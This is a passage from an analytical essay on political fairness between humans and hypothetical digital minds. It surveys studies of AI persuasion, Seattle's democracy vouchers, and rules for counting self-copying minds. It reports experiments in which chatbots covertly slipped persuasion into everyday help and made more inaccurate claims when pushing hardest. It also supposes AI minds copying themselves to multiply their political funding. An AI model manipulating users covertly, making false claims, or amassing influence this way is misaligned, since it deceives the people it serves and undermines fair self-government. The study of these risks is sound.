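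There are also reasons to expect money to have a larger effect than researchers have seen among humans. Most studies measure campaigns in which opponents could respond. A donor with enough money could buy the television station instead of its advertising slots, or fund newspapers, research institutes and schools for decades. Experiments lasting a few weeks would detect almost none of this influence.

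The agreement between rich and middle-income Americans may not carry over to digital members and humans either. Rich and middle-income Americans both need roads, hospitals and clean air, so the richer group will often vote for things the other wants. Digital members would share some interests with humans, such as reliable electricity and low crime, but would have little use for hospitals. Humans and digital members might regularly want opposite policies on copying, hardware taxes and electricity prices. Unequal influence that did limited harm among humans would then decide many more questions.

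Evidence about access carries over best to digital donors, because legislators have limited time whoever asks for it. Just describing people as donors made a meeting with senior officials about five times as likely. If donating alone has this effect, legislators who depended on digital donors for most of their campaign money would have a strong reason to see them first.

Better data could reduce the uncertainty before any digital member exists. Researchers could repeat the experiment on congressional offices with donations of different sizes, to see whether access keeps growing with money or levels off. A rich donor or party could run months of heavy one-sided advertising in districts that researchers choose at random, ideally in races for minor offices. Linking anonymous tax or wealth records to opinion surveys would show how often the richest thousandth of humans disagree with everyone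 else, and which side gets its way when they do.

The most useful evidence on limits would come from comparing places that had a cap on independent spending with similar places that did not. Researchers would need to track which laws legislators passed afterwards as well as who won the elections. If donors lost access and policy moved towards public opinion on questions where the rich disagree with the public, that would be good reason to expect a cap to restrain digital members too. If donors moved their money into media companies and kept their influence, the community would have to look beyond campaign spending.

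## How far AI systems can out-persuade people

A digital member with $1 million to spend could buy advertisements or talk to voters one at a time. In short text conversations, current AI systems have changed more minds than champion debaters, professional canvassers and campaign advertisements. But when researchers let people use a persuasive chatbot as they liked for eight weeks, the users' views hardly changed.

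In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI systems what to argue, so the results are direct evidence only about AI as a tool, not about digital members of a community who pursue their own interests. A digital member might argue for its own causes for decades, though voters might trust it less on a question where it stood to gain.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which had 76,977 participants in Britain and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. On average across the versions of the experiment, their agreement rose 9.4 points more than that of people who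 had no such conversation.

Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Making models bigger helped less than many people had feared. The results suggest that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. The researchers also tried post-training methods of their own. In the most successful one, a second model scored at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

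Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

These gains came with lower accuracy. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the more claims they made, the less accurate those claims tended to be. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

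The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to invent facts in one test, it made slightly more false claims but did not persuade more people. A law against political lies would therefore probably leave most of a digital member's advantage intact, though it might be worth having for its own sake.

### Debaters, canvassers and donors

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled humans, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI system. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

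| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters in the study had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no debater or online worker had a larger estimated persuasive effect than the AI average.

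Coaching did not close the gap. The researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then made about 50% more factual claims but became only one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. Compared only with AI conversations in the same round of the study, they were 6.0 points behind before the coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

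AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the charity. After each conversation, the participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

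These were text conversations between strangers. A canvasser may be more persuasive on a doorstep, and a friend may be more persuasive than a stranger. Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

### AI at human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

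The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

This suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from volume rather than better reasoning, which matters for the dispute over whether superior ability is unfair. A digital member that won votes this way would be acting much like a rich advertiser that fills every slot. But under Rawls's formula, volume is objectionable only if other members cannot match it, and almost anyone can afford a fast chatbot.

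Even at human speed, the AI was as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and so about twice as persuasive as an ordinary online worker. A speed limit would therefore still leave a digital member much more persuasive than the bus driver.

### Campaign advertisements and petitions

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven recent models with advertisements, a more familiar use of political money, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that a state charges its own residents rose by 13.5 percentage points with a campaign video of under a minute and by 20.3 with the chatbots. The chatbots moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement tested in an earlier study.

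The comparison overstates how effective the chatbots would be as a campaign tool. The typical conversation contained over 600 words of argument from the chatbot, and participants had to keep replying, whereas a voter can look away from an advertisement. A campaign would also have to find people willing to talk to a chatbot for that long.

The experiments also cast some doubt on whether facts make chatbots more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts made no difference to persuasion overall, and it made GPT-5 much less persuasive. Conversations in which the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their state representative, tended to change more minds than conversations full of sources and numbers. This is only a correlation, and chatbots may have made such requests mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

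AI systems can get people to act politically as well as change their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI systems asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and nuclear weapons. Talking to a persuasive chatbot instead of a neutral one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

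The strategies that changed the most opinions differed from those that collected the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with about 24 for a mixture of all the strategies. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A digital member with few human sympathisers might therefore find it easier to mobilise all of them than to persuade its opponents.

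### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, people discussed a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for everyday tasks. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups.

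For one group, the chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the question, the stealth persuasion would have changed the result by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

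The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the stealth group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, but by the end 40% had still never seen basic income mentioned. They had chosen the topic partly because it is relevant to ordinary questions about work and money. Abortion would have been a much worse choice, since it appeared in only 0.04% of conversations.

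People whose interests gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income had over twice as many persuasive conversations as others, yet their views moved no further, so the rarity of such conversations is not the whole explanation. The chatbot's remarks about basic income were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one, and a few sentences in the middle of household budget advice are probably easy to forget.

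Arguing harder would have risked putting users off. Even with these brief remarks, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to go on using it. But a company could train a model to favour its views instead of just adding an instruction, and people might come to rely on a chatbot more over several years than they did in three months. A shift of one percentage point could also decide a close election.

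### Buying an audience

A persuader has to reach people before it can change their minds, as *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* emphasises. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign spends $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods. Although AI systems have a large advantage in conversation, they therefore reduce the cost per persuaded voter by about a quarter to a half.

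Participants in the experiments were attentive because the researchers paid them, often about £12 an hour. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain gave this payment as one reason for caution in applying the 2025 results to a real campaign, but a rich digital member could also pay its audience.

Suppose a persuasive conversation costs $4, including a payment to the listener. A human member with $100 could buy 25 conversations a year, and a digital member with $1 million could buy 250,000. Together, the 1,000 digital members could pay for 250 conversations a year with every human in the community, about one every working day. Many people would refuse or stop listening, so the later conversations would achieve much less than the first. Humans who wanted to make the opposite case would still have trouble getting people to listen.

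Persuasive skill matters most for members who can already reach voters. A brilliant digital member with $100 to spend would reach about as few voters as anyone else with $100, unless people sought it out for its reputation. Equal budgets would remove most of the gap in how many people members could reach, though some members would still be more persuasive than others.

### Limits on volume and speed

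The human-speed result suggests a remedy somewhat like a spending cap. A community could limit the length and speed of messages from AI systems, whether members or tools, without restricting their content. It could also limit how many people each member may contact.

The table compares a digital member with a human member as persuasive as the ordinary online workers. It is based on the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and on the assumptions that a conversation costs both members the same and that each new conversation is as effective as the last.

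| Rule | Digital lead per conversation | Digital lead in conversations | Combined lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | about 2.7 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | about 27,000 to 1 |
| Human length and speed | about 2 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | about 21,000 to 1 |
| Same number of conversations for everyone | about 2.7 to 1 | equal | about 2.7 to 1 |
| Both limits | about 2 to 1 | equal | about 2 to 1 |

A speed limit does little by itself because a digital member could hold thousands of slow conversations at once. Limiting the number of conversations does far more, and a spending cap would have much the same effect if reaching people costs money. The speed limit becomes useful once members have similar reach, because most of the remaining gap then comes from what happens within each conversation.

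A speed limit gives voters time to think and to check what they hear, but participants felt they learned less from the slower AI. The community could reduce this drawback by applying the limit only to messages that voters had not asked for, so that someone who wanted a digital economist's full analysis of the budget could still read it. US courts might strike down even this narrower limit, as the Supreme Court did with the spending limits in *Buckley*.

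A limit on volume might also do less to curb AI systems' influence on political action than their influence on opinions. If something other than facts moves people to sign petitions, a short emotional appeal at human speed could work almost as well as a long one. Nobody has tested this, and the human-speed condition measured only opinions.

Disclosure would restrict speech less. Researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot is trying to persuade them does reduce its effect, even on issues where AI had already proved persuasive.

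Warnings can also make people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions that 2,144 Americans held. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party made the corrections 28% less effective. A rich member could pay to spread such warnings about an opponent's honest AI adviser. A neutral statement of who is paying for a message, and what they want, would be harder to misuse.

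### Rival AI advocates

Humans could also answer a persuasive digital member with AI advocates of their own. None of these experiments shows what would happen then, because each participant heard from only one side. In an experiment on the 2024 presidential election, described in Scientific American, people talked to a system that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Two equally good advocates might roughly cancel each other out, or they might make so many claims that voters stop listening to both.

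Persuasive AI may not be hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues used the method of scoring several possible replies to make a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can often run on a laptop. If this remains true of later systems, a human with $100 could have an advocate nearly as good as a digital member's, and the per-conversation lead shown in the table would almost vanish, though someone would still have to pay to reach an audience.

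Equal access to the best models would not guarantee a fair contest if a few members controlled them. In their report on the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for. Suppose the digital members owned every company that makes a popular assistant. An assistant might then write an excellent case against a tax on computing hardware and a mediocre case for one, and a human who used it to campaign for the tax would be unlikely to notice.

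Outside auditors might notice if an assistant favored one side, because they could repeatedly ask it to argue each side and compare the results. Velez and colleagues similarly recommend independent audits, because a chatbot's hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in its replies. A community could also fund a public AI advocate that any member could use. It would need to choose the supplier carefully and guarantee the advocate's users a way of reaching voters, such as free airtime or an equal number of publicly funded messages.

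## Do equal funding and spending caps survive copying?

Free airtime, democracy vouchers and spending caps treat members equally by giving or allowing each the same amount. This works among humans because nobody can turn into 1,000 people overnight. A digital member might be able to copy itself that many times, and each copy could then claim an equal share.

### Three plans for equal public funding

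In *Clipping Coupons for Democracy*, Hasen (1996) proposed giving every American voter $100 in vouchers for federal elections. Voters could give them to candidates or interest groups, and the government would ban almost all private money from those campaigns. American courts would probably strike down such a ban because it would cover independent expenditures.

In *Voting with Dollars* (2002), Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed a system that would allow more private money. BeVier (2003) explains in *What Ails Us?* that each voter would get 50 "Patriot dollars": $25 for presidential candidates, $15 for the Senate and $10 for the House. People could also give their own money, up to $5,000 in a House race and $100,000 in a presidential one, but only through a blind trust that hid who had given what. A donor could tell a candidate that she had sent $50,000, but so could someone who had sent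 nothing, so the candidate would not know whom to reward.

BeVier doubts that this plan would make people care about politics or end deals with special interests. She thinks citizens most need to see what their officials are doing. The blind trust also would not stop a digital member from openly buying independent advertisements to please a senator.

The French economist Julia Cagé would restrict private money much more. In the Green European Journal interview *We Need Public Financing of Democracy*, she proposes giving each citizen €7 of public money a year to direct to a political movement, and capping each person's own donations at €200. The limit on gifts to a French party was then €7,500. Néron (2019), in *Voting with Euros*, connects her plan to Rawls and explains that France's tax system subsidises rich donors. Someone who earned €100,000 and gave €7,500 got €4,950 back, while a donor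 too poor to owe income tax got nothing.

### Seattle's experience

Seattle's voters approved democracy vouchers in 2015, and residents first used them in 2017. In a regular election year, each eligible resident gets four publicly funded $25 vouchers to donate to candidates. Registered voters receive them automatically, and other adults can apply if federal law lets them donate to campaigns, as it does for lawful permanent residents. Ohio, by contrast, forbids lawful permanent residents to donate even their own money to candidates.

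Candidates qualify by collecting signatures and small contributions from residents. They must also accept a spending cap and lower limits on private contributions.

Most Seattle residents don't use their vouchers. *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* (Sundberg 2025) reports that 7.6% of eligible residents used them in 2021 and 4.7% in 2023. According to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*, the city mailed just over 517,000 packets in 2025 and 45,773 people returned vouchers, or about 9%. Candidates received $3.7 million of the $9 million available.

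These figures are low partly because candidates must stop redeeming vouchers when they reach their caps. KNKX (2025) reports that voucher use cannot rise much above 10% under the caps. Still, fewer residents donated before vouchers. Only 1.7% of adult residents donated to a campaign in 2015, the last election before the program. A University of Washington study cited by Sundberg found that the number of donors rose by 350% over the first two elections with vouchers.

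Researchers disagree about how closely the new donors resemble the city as a whole. McCabe and Heerwig concluded in *Diversifying the Donor Pool* (2019) that vouchers had made donors somewhat more representative of the electorate, but still not representative. Dēmos' *Democracy Vouchers* (2026), which argues for such programmes, says that by 2021 Seattle had greatly reduced or almost eliminated the racial gap in giving.

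*Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors* (Yorgason, 2024) followed 146,626 people who stayed registered in Seattle from 2005 to 2021. Giving rose in every group, but it rose most among people already likely to donate: white, richer and older residents, Democrats and frequent voters. For every 100 new donors in the second-lowest tenth of incomes, there were about 117 in the second-highest.

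McCabe and Heerwig compared voucher users with people who gave cash in the same year. Yorgason argues that this comparison is misleading because poorer donors often switched from cash to vouchers while richer ones kept giving cash. Her method better shows whom the vouchers brought in, but it leaves out everyone who moved to Seattle or turned 18 after 2005.

Under Rawls's standard, someone who knows about the vouchers and throws them away has no complaint, but someone who has never heard of them may have one, because they had little chance to use them. Surveys for the city in 2019 found that only about half of residents had heard of the programme, and that white and wealthy people were more likely to know about it.

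The effects on candidates are clearer. From 2017 to 2024, 89% of general-election candidates took part, according to Sludge's *New Book Examines Seattle Democracy Voucher Program's Success* (2025), and every winner did in 2025. The University of Washington study found that vouchers increased the number of candidates and made it harder for incumbents to win. Yorgason found little change in candidates' age, sex, race or income. *Do Democracy Vouchers help democracy?* (2023) estimates that the programme raised voter turnout by 4.9 percentage points.

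Two property owners sued Seattle over the property tax that pays for its vouchers, saying it forced them to fund political speech they opposed. The Washington Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Elster v. City of Seattle* (2019). Justice Gonzalez reasoned that residents, not the city, choose who gets the money, and that paying the tax does not associate anyone with a candidate's message. He distinguished vouchers from Arizona's matching funds, which penalised candidates for spending more. In March 2020, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal (City of Seattle, 2020).

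In August 2025, 59% of Seattle voters voted to renew the property tax for democracy vouchers for ten years, which should raise about $45 million (Ballotpedia's *Seattle, Washington, Proposition 1, Democracy Voucher Program Property Tax Renewal Measure*).

### Money outside the voucher programme

The Seattle Times editorial board opposed the renewal because the programme had not limited independent expenditures, "so big-money interests still get to play". Sundberg confirms that outside spending in city elections has soared. In the 2025 race for mayor, for example, a committee supporting the incumbent, Bruce Harrell, had raised $1.07 million by early October, and one supporting his challenger, Katie Wilson, about $86,000. The Stranger put the candidates' own funds at roughly $900,000 each, so Harrell's side had about twice as much money in total.

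Supporters reply that outside spending has grown across the country, so vouchers did not cause the increase. The Sightline Institute (2025), which helped design the programme, adds that large gifts and gifts from outside the city have fallen sharply. But it means gifts to candidates, and a donor who can no longer give a candidate $5,000 may send the money to an independent committee instead.

Wilson won anyway (Johnson 2025). A single race is weak evidence about the effect of money, but vouchers helped a challenger who had never held office raise as much for her own campaign as the mayor did. People who want every serious candidate to get a hearing would hope for this. The candidates' chances were still unequal, because Harrell's supporters could add a million dollars.

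Both candidates reached their voucher limits, and on 2 October the city released them from their spending caps. They could then raise more cash but could not redeem any more vouchers. Stephen Paolini, a political consultant, wants released candidates to be able to keep redeeming vouchers. This would help candidates with poorer supporters. But if outside spending for one candidate automatically triggered more public money for another, the city might face the objection that defeated Arizona's scheme.

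### One mind becomes a thousand

Suppose the community of one million humans and 1,000 digital members caps everyone's political spending at $200 a year. The humans still have only $100 each, so they can spend $100 million in total. The digital members can spend $200,000, about 0.2% of the combined amount.

Now suppose each digital member makes 999 copies of itself and divides its $1 million budget equally. That makes a million digital minds with $1,000 each, and each may spend $200. Together they can spend $200 million, or two thirds of the total. If each original became 5,000 minds, they could spend their whole billion dollars, just as they could without the cap.

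Replacing private money with $100 vouchers does not solve the problem:

| Rule | Digital share before copying | Digital share after copying |
|---|---|---|
| $200 spending cap | about 0.2% | about 67% |
| $100 vouchers only, and everyone uses them | about 0.1% | 50% |
| $100 vouchers only, but just 9% of humans use them | about 1% | about 92% |

The last row assumes that humans use vouchers about as often as people in Seattle did in 2025 and that digital minds always use theirs, since copies made to win an election would be very unlikely to leave them unused.

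Vouchers are more vulnerable to copying than caps in one way. A digital member needs its own money to exploit a spending cap, but a voucher programme would pay even a penniless mind $100 of political money for each copy. The cost to the public would double to $200 million. If the community refused to spend more, everyone's voucher would shrink to about $50, and the copies would receive half the money that had gone to humans.

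Speed would help the copies too. Ackerman and Ayres wanted to double early gifts of Patriot dollars until candidates had received 5% of the money available. If there were two million members, 100,000 digital minds could use up the whole bonus by donating in the first minute.

Seattle's limit on what each candidate may receive gives some protection. The copies could bring their favourite candidate up to the limit but no further, and humans could still bring a rival up to the same limit. This helps only if the humans agree on a rival and enough of them use their vouchers.

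A digital share of 50% is not unjust in itself. If a million digital minds have lives and opinions of their own, they make up half the community and should have half the money. The objection is that 1,000 minds reached this share by copying themselves, and the copies may not yet hold any views that the originals don't.

### Four rules for counting copies

A community could try several rules to prevent this. The table shows how much each would let one digital member and its 999 copies spend under the $200 cap.

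| Rule | What the 1,000 minds may spend |
|---|---|
| One entitlement for each lineage | $200 in total, which they must agree how to use |
| An entitlement split among the copies | 20 cents each |
| An 18-year waiting period for new minds | $200 for the original; $200 for each copy after 18 years |
| A limit on creating minds | $200 each, but most of the copies are never made |

The first two rules keep the digital members' share at 0.2%, however many copies they make. Both rules work well while the copies are nearly identical. Bostrom and Shulman point out that two copies of a mind may be more closely related than a human is to her own distant past self, and suggest that copies could share some rights and responsibilities.

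Their argument gets weaker as the copies grow apart. Suppose a digital lawyer makes a copy, and 20 years later one of them represents tenants while the other owns blocks of flats. Under the lineage rule they would have to agree on how to use one voucher. They could split it to support different candidates, but each would then have half as much to give as a human, or only ten cents in a lineage of 1,000, just because they were once the same mind.

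Under both rules, a mind could also lose out because of someone else's crime. If a political opponent stole a digital member's software and ran 999 copies, the original would lose control of its entitlement or keep only a thousandth of it. The law would therefore have to exclude copies made without the original's consent. Those copies would also be victims, and Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping.

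A waiting period deals better with copies that grow apart, because it gives them time to do so and then treats them as full members. The law would have to measure the period in calendar years, because a mind that thought 1,000 times faster than a human would experience 18 years in less than a week. The law should also count only the time a copy spent running, or someone could store a million identical copies and switch them on just before they qualified.

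None of these three rules is much use against new minds that someone has built to share an opinion. A hardware company could separately train 10,000 digital minds, all firmly opposed to a tax on computing hardware. They would have no common original, so each would count as its own lineage and get a full entitlement. A waiting period would only delay this, since the company could build the minds now and have 10,000 reliable supporters in 18 years.

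A limit on creating minds would cover new minds as well as copies. If the digital population could grow by no more than 1% a year, 1,000 members would need nearly 700 years to become a million. Enforcement would be intrusive, however, because anyone with enough hardware could create minds in secret. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to monitor even privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then erase its own memory of everything else. People would still have to trust whoever chose the inspector.

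The community would also need a rule for digital minds from abroad. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asks whether an AI system made in the United States would become a Chinese citizen if someone copied it and sent it to China. If arriving copies became members at once, a digital member could make copies of itself in a country without limits on copying and bring them home before an election.

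### Would the same rules be fair to human families?

Human families also multiply entitlements. A couple with three children may eventually have five votes and five sets of vouchers. Under American federal law, children may give their own money to candidates, so a rich family of five could give one candidate $35,000, while a single person could give $7,000. Identical twins each get a vote, even if they agree about everything.

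Shared ancestry and shared opinions are therefore not enough to justify giving several minds one entitlement. The speed and reliability of copying are a better reason. A copy of an adult mind begins with the original's political opinions, whereas twins begin separate lives before they have any, and nobody has twins in order to win the next election.

A waiting period is the easiest rule to defend to a digital member, because human children also wait 18 years. A limit on creating minds is the hardest to defend, since few humans would accept needing a permit to have children. The community could at least let the digital population grow as fast as the human one, so that the limit didn't shrink digital members' share of the population.

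American campaign law suggests another partial remedy, since it forbids people to get around contribution limits by giving money through someone else. If a digital member gave each of its copies $1,000 and told them how to spend it, the community could similarly count the spending as the original's own. This would stop the scheme in the worked example, but it would not cover copies that earned their own money or copies that needed no instructions because they already agreed with the original. It would also not help with vouchers, because the public provides the money.

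The most promising arrangement combines several of these rules. Copies could split their original's entitlement at first and each qualify for a full one after 18 years. The community could also limit how many new digital minds of any kind received full entitlements each year, which would need far less surveillance than limiting how many were created. But if a company made a million minds at once, most of them would wait for centuries through no fault of their own. The community would have to protect their other rights while they waited, and could require a deposit for each new mind to discourage mass production.

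### What proof of personhood can verify

All of these rules require officials to know how many members there are. Seattle relies largely on voter registration, which works because a human has one body and usually leaves a trail of records from birth. Online, one person can pretend to be many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to prevent this by giving each human only one credential, ideally without revealing their identity.

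Some schemes rely on physical presence. *Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which people gather for an event and each leaves with a single token. If every event takes place at the same time, nobody can attend two. Other schemes use biometrics. World, a company Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, photographs each person's irises and checks that they haven't enrolled before.

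*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that people be able to use it with different services without anyone linking their activities. A voucher office could then check, without learning a human's name, that she had not already claimed this year's voucher.

These schemes can establish that a distinct human enrolled, but not who is using the credential now. A poor person could sell her credential, or let an AI system decide how to use her voucher. The schemes are therefore good at stopping someone from enrolling a million invented people, but much worse at stopping someone from paying real people for the use of their credentials.

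They would also exclude every digital member, since a digital mind has no iris and could attend an event only by using a robot. This is an advantage if the community wants to keep AI tools from claiming vouchers, but a community that has admitted digital minds as members needs another way to count them.

The voucher office could identify each digital member by a secret digital key and refuse any key already used that year. If a member copied itself, each copy would have the same key, so exact copies would share one entitlement without the office needing to know how many there were. Counting computers would not work, because there could be far more or far fewer computers than minds running on them.

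The difficulty begins when a mind without a key asks for one. Officials could compare its software with existing members' software, which would reveal an exact copy and perhaps a slightly altered one. But a developer could avoid detection by training a new mind to imitate an old one's opinions without copying its software. No software test could reliably show whether the new mind had reached those opinions for itself, and governments do not ask human voters to prove this either.

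An annual limit on new entitlements would be much easier to check. Officials would only need to count the keys they had issued that year, and could stop when they reached the limit.
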